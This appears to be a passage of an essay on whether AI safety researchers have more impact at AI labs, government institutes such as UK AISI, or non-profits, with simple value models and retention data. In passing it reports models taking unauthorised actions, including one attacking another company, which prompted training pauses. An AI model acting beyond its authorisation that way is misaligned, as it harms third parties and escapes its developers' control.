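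The calculation favours the labs because the only harm it counts from faster progress is lost safety research. Faster progress also gives governments and the public less time to respond. If a year's delay were worth ten times as much as the safety research done that year, she would have to be 75 percent as useful as an average safety worker.

What she invents also matters. A general training method could advance capabilities as much as 20 average workers do in a year, and would then need to be worth 1.5 years of average safety work even on the more favourable assumption. If someone else would have invented it a few months later, the harm is smaller, but so is the benefit. The objection is therefore most serious for exceptional researchers who design new ways to train models, and much weaker for those who test models for dangerous abilities.

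### Influence on the companies' decisions

Researchers sometimes join labs to be near important decisions. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, someone about to start on a lab's safety team gives this reason, along with the chance to learn how development and internal politics work.

Staff can speak with some authority as a group. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter on slowing AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response to these concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions.

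That pause is some evidence that safety staff have influence, but managers have reason enough to stop and investigate when a model attacks another company, even without pressure from safety staff. OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks. Either Anthropic's safety staff could not prevent that change or some of them did not want to.

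Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is evidence for both sides. Coxon, who had worked on training models, not on safety, criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the colleagues who publicly agreed with parts of the criticism lead safety work at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

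If leaders of safety teams cannot get their company to stop without a plan, a new recruit is unlikely to. Yet their posts made the warning harder to dismiss. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. A professor making the same claims would probably have had a smaller audience. It is hard to know how much of the surge Hubinger and Marks caused, because Coxon's post had already spread widely.

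Departures can also change what the remaining staff believe. Irving suspects an "evaporative cooling effect", in which people who distrust the labs' methods leave and the optimists stay. If 40 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and half of those leave, the proportion who are worried falls from 40 to 25 percent. This is a reason for worried researchers to stay. It also means a newcomer may hear fewer doubts at a lab than she would elsewhere, and her shares in the company give her a reason to find the optimists convincing.

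### Irving's case for leaving

Irving left the labs for UK AISI before he co-founded Resolution. In an earlier statement for AISI, he wrote that he expected to have much more impact there than on a lab's technical safety team. He said that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially for senior researchers.

By the time he spoke to Reed, on 29 June 2026, he had moved to Resolution. He said that safety researchers at labs are wrong "on the margin" to stay, and that many should join governments. A lab already has many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or non-profit. He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

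Suppose the value of a safety team rises with the logarithm of its size:

V = k ln(n)

One more person adds about k/n, where n is the number of safety staff and k is how much the organisation's safety work matters. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff in March. If a government team has 20, the next person there adds ten times as much as the next person at OpenAI, provided k is the same. OpenAI is the better choice only if its k is more than ten times as large. If value instead rises with the square root of team size, OpenAI's k needs to be only about three times as large.

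In the logarithmic version, the next hire at OpenAI contributes about 19 percent as much as the average member of its team. If that average matches the field's, her contribution is above the 7.5 percent threshold calculated above but far below 75 percent. A person can therefore think that lab safety teams do a lot of good and still doubt that they should join one.

The same reasoning does not apply to every lab. Olson counted only two or three safety staff at xAI, so another person there could add a great deal if managers listened to her. If they ignored her, k would be close to zero despite the small team.

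Irving anticipates the objection that nobody else is pursuing a researcher's idea. He advises researchers to see themselves more broadly, as safety researchers who could advise a government on many subjects, and expects the lab to continue some of their work. This advice may suit exceptional researchers less well than others, because their ideas are harder for colleagues to take over, though they may also be hard to replace in government.

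Irving has an interest in the answer, since Resolution was recruiting when the interview appeared. Lab employees do too, through their salaries and shares. But he has seen the work from inside two labs, a government and a non-profit, which few other people have.

### Work that companies cannot do for themselves

Irving thinks a government researcher has useful access to national security officials and policymakers, and that some governments listen only to other governments. AISI could present its own research to foreign officials alongside work from METR or Apollo Research, and the officials would take it more seriously than if those non-profits presented alone. One person at AISI can therefore increase the effect of research done elsewhere, which counting safety jobs would not measure.

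People may also trust outside evidence more. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objected that much of the evidence about AI comes from companies with a commercial reason to make their models look robust. Bloom argues that AISI has better incentives because its senior staff could work at a lab and have chosen not to. He concedes that some junior staff may hope for a lab job later and so have a reason to avoid annoying the labs.

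Chandar and Frazier, of Stanford and the University of Texas, warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as the labs draw professors and students away. They call the resulting concentration of knowledge the "Silicon Tower". A company can publish a former professor's research, but it does not replace the classes she would have taught to future officials and judges. Schneier and Sanders likewise want universities to commit to public-interest research instead of competing with the labs on pay.

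Professors who stay outside AI companies will find it hard to keep up with models they cannot access. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety research increasingly happens at companies and non-profits, which have more resources than universities and can move faster. One of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* suspected that the AI safety community was somewhat prejudiced against academic research. A good university paper may therefore have less effect than the same paper from a lab.

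Most governments have no system for reviewing AI risks like the one for new medicines, The Star reports. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, worries that institutions move more slowly than the technology. An AISI researcher can find a danger months before the public would, but that helps only if somebody can make the company fix it.

### Movement between employers

The founders of Anthropic are the best-known people to have left OpenAI with safety in mind. Their departure created a major centre of safety research, but also another competitor in the race that Coxon complained about. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some of the people building safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week in February 2026.

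Others return to the company they left. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI in summer 2026 to work on AI that improves itself (relayed in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). A count of departures from safety teams would treat her exit the same as that of Irving, who moved to government.

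The available data cover researchers and engineers in general. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many recent hires stayed, and Fortune (2026) published the data company Zeki's figures on hiring and departures.

| Company | Share of people hired in the previous two years who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
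| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends on a company's growth as well as its staff's loyalty. If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave in a year and it doubles in size, it must have hired 1,100, or 11 for each departure. A company of the same size that also loses 100 but grows by 10 percent has hired two for each departure. Anthropic's high ratio therefore does not prove that its staff are unusually content, although SignalFire's figures also put it slightly ahead.

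People seem to move mostly between labs. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. In Zeki's data, 60 percent of those who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The other 40 percent includes people who went to start-ups and all other companies, so the share who went to governments, universities or non-profits is probably much lower.

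None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. If safety staff follow the same pattern, labs' safety teams will often hire from each other. Such moves could still help if the new employer makes better use of the person, but they do not add anyone to the field.

### What would have happened otherwise

To judge a particular job, we would need to know what the employer and the wider field would have done if the person had worked elsewhere. Barnes's debate experiments needed no lab model, so somebody outside the companies could have done them, though perhaps years later. The investigation of the rogue models needed insiders, but not necessarily any particular one. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon carried weight because of his post, and someone else in it might have kept quiet.

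An independent researcher could test Irving's claim that the labs would continue most of their researchers' work by tracking what happens after people leave. Suppose 40 safety researchers leave labs in a year and each lists her unfinished projects. A year later, the independent researcher could check which projects the labs had completed, published or used in a model. If the labs had done so for 35 of the 40 people, most of those who left were easy to replace. If they had done so for ten, the labs probably lost work that nobody else was ready to do.

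The same researcher should also follow people who leave AISI and the non-profits, since they may be just as replaceable. She would need the labs' cooperation because much of their work is secret, and she would learn little about people's influence on decisions. She would also have to ask former colleagues why they dropped a project, because some will have decided it was not worth finishing.
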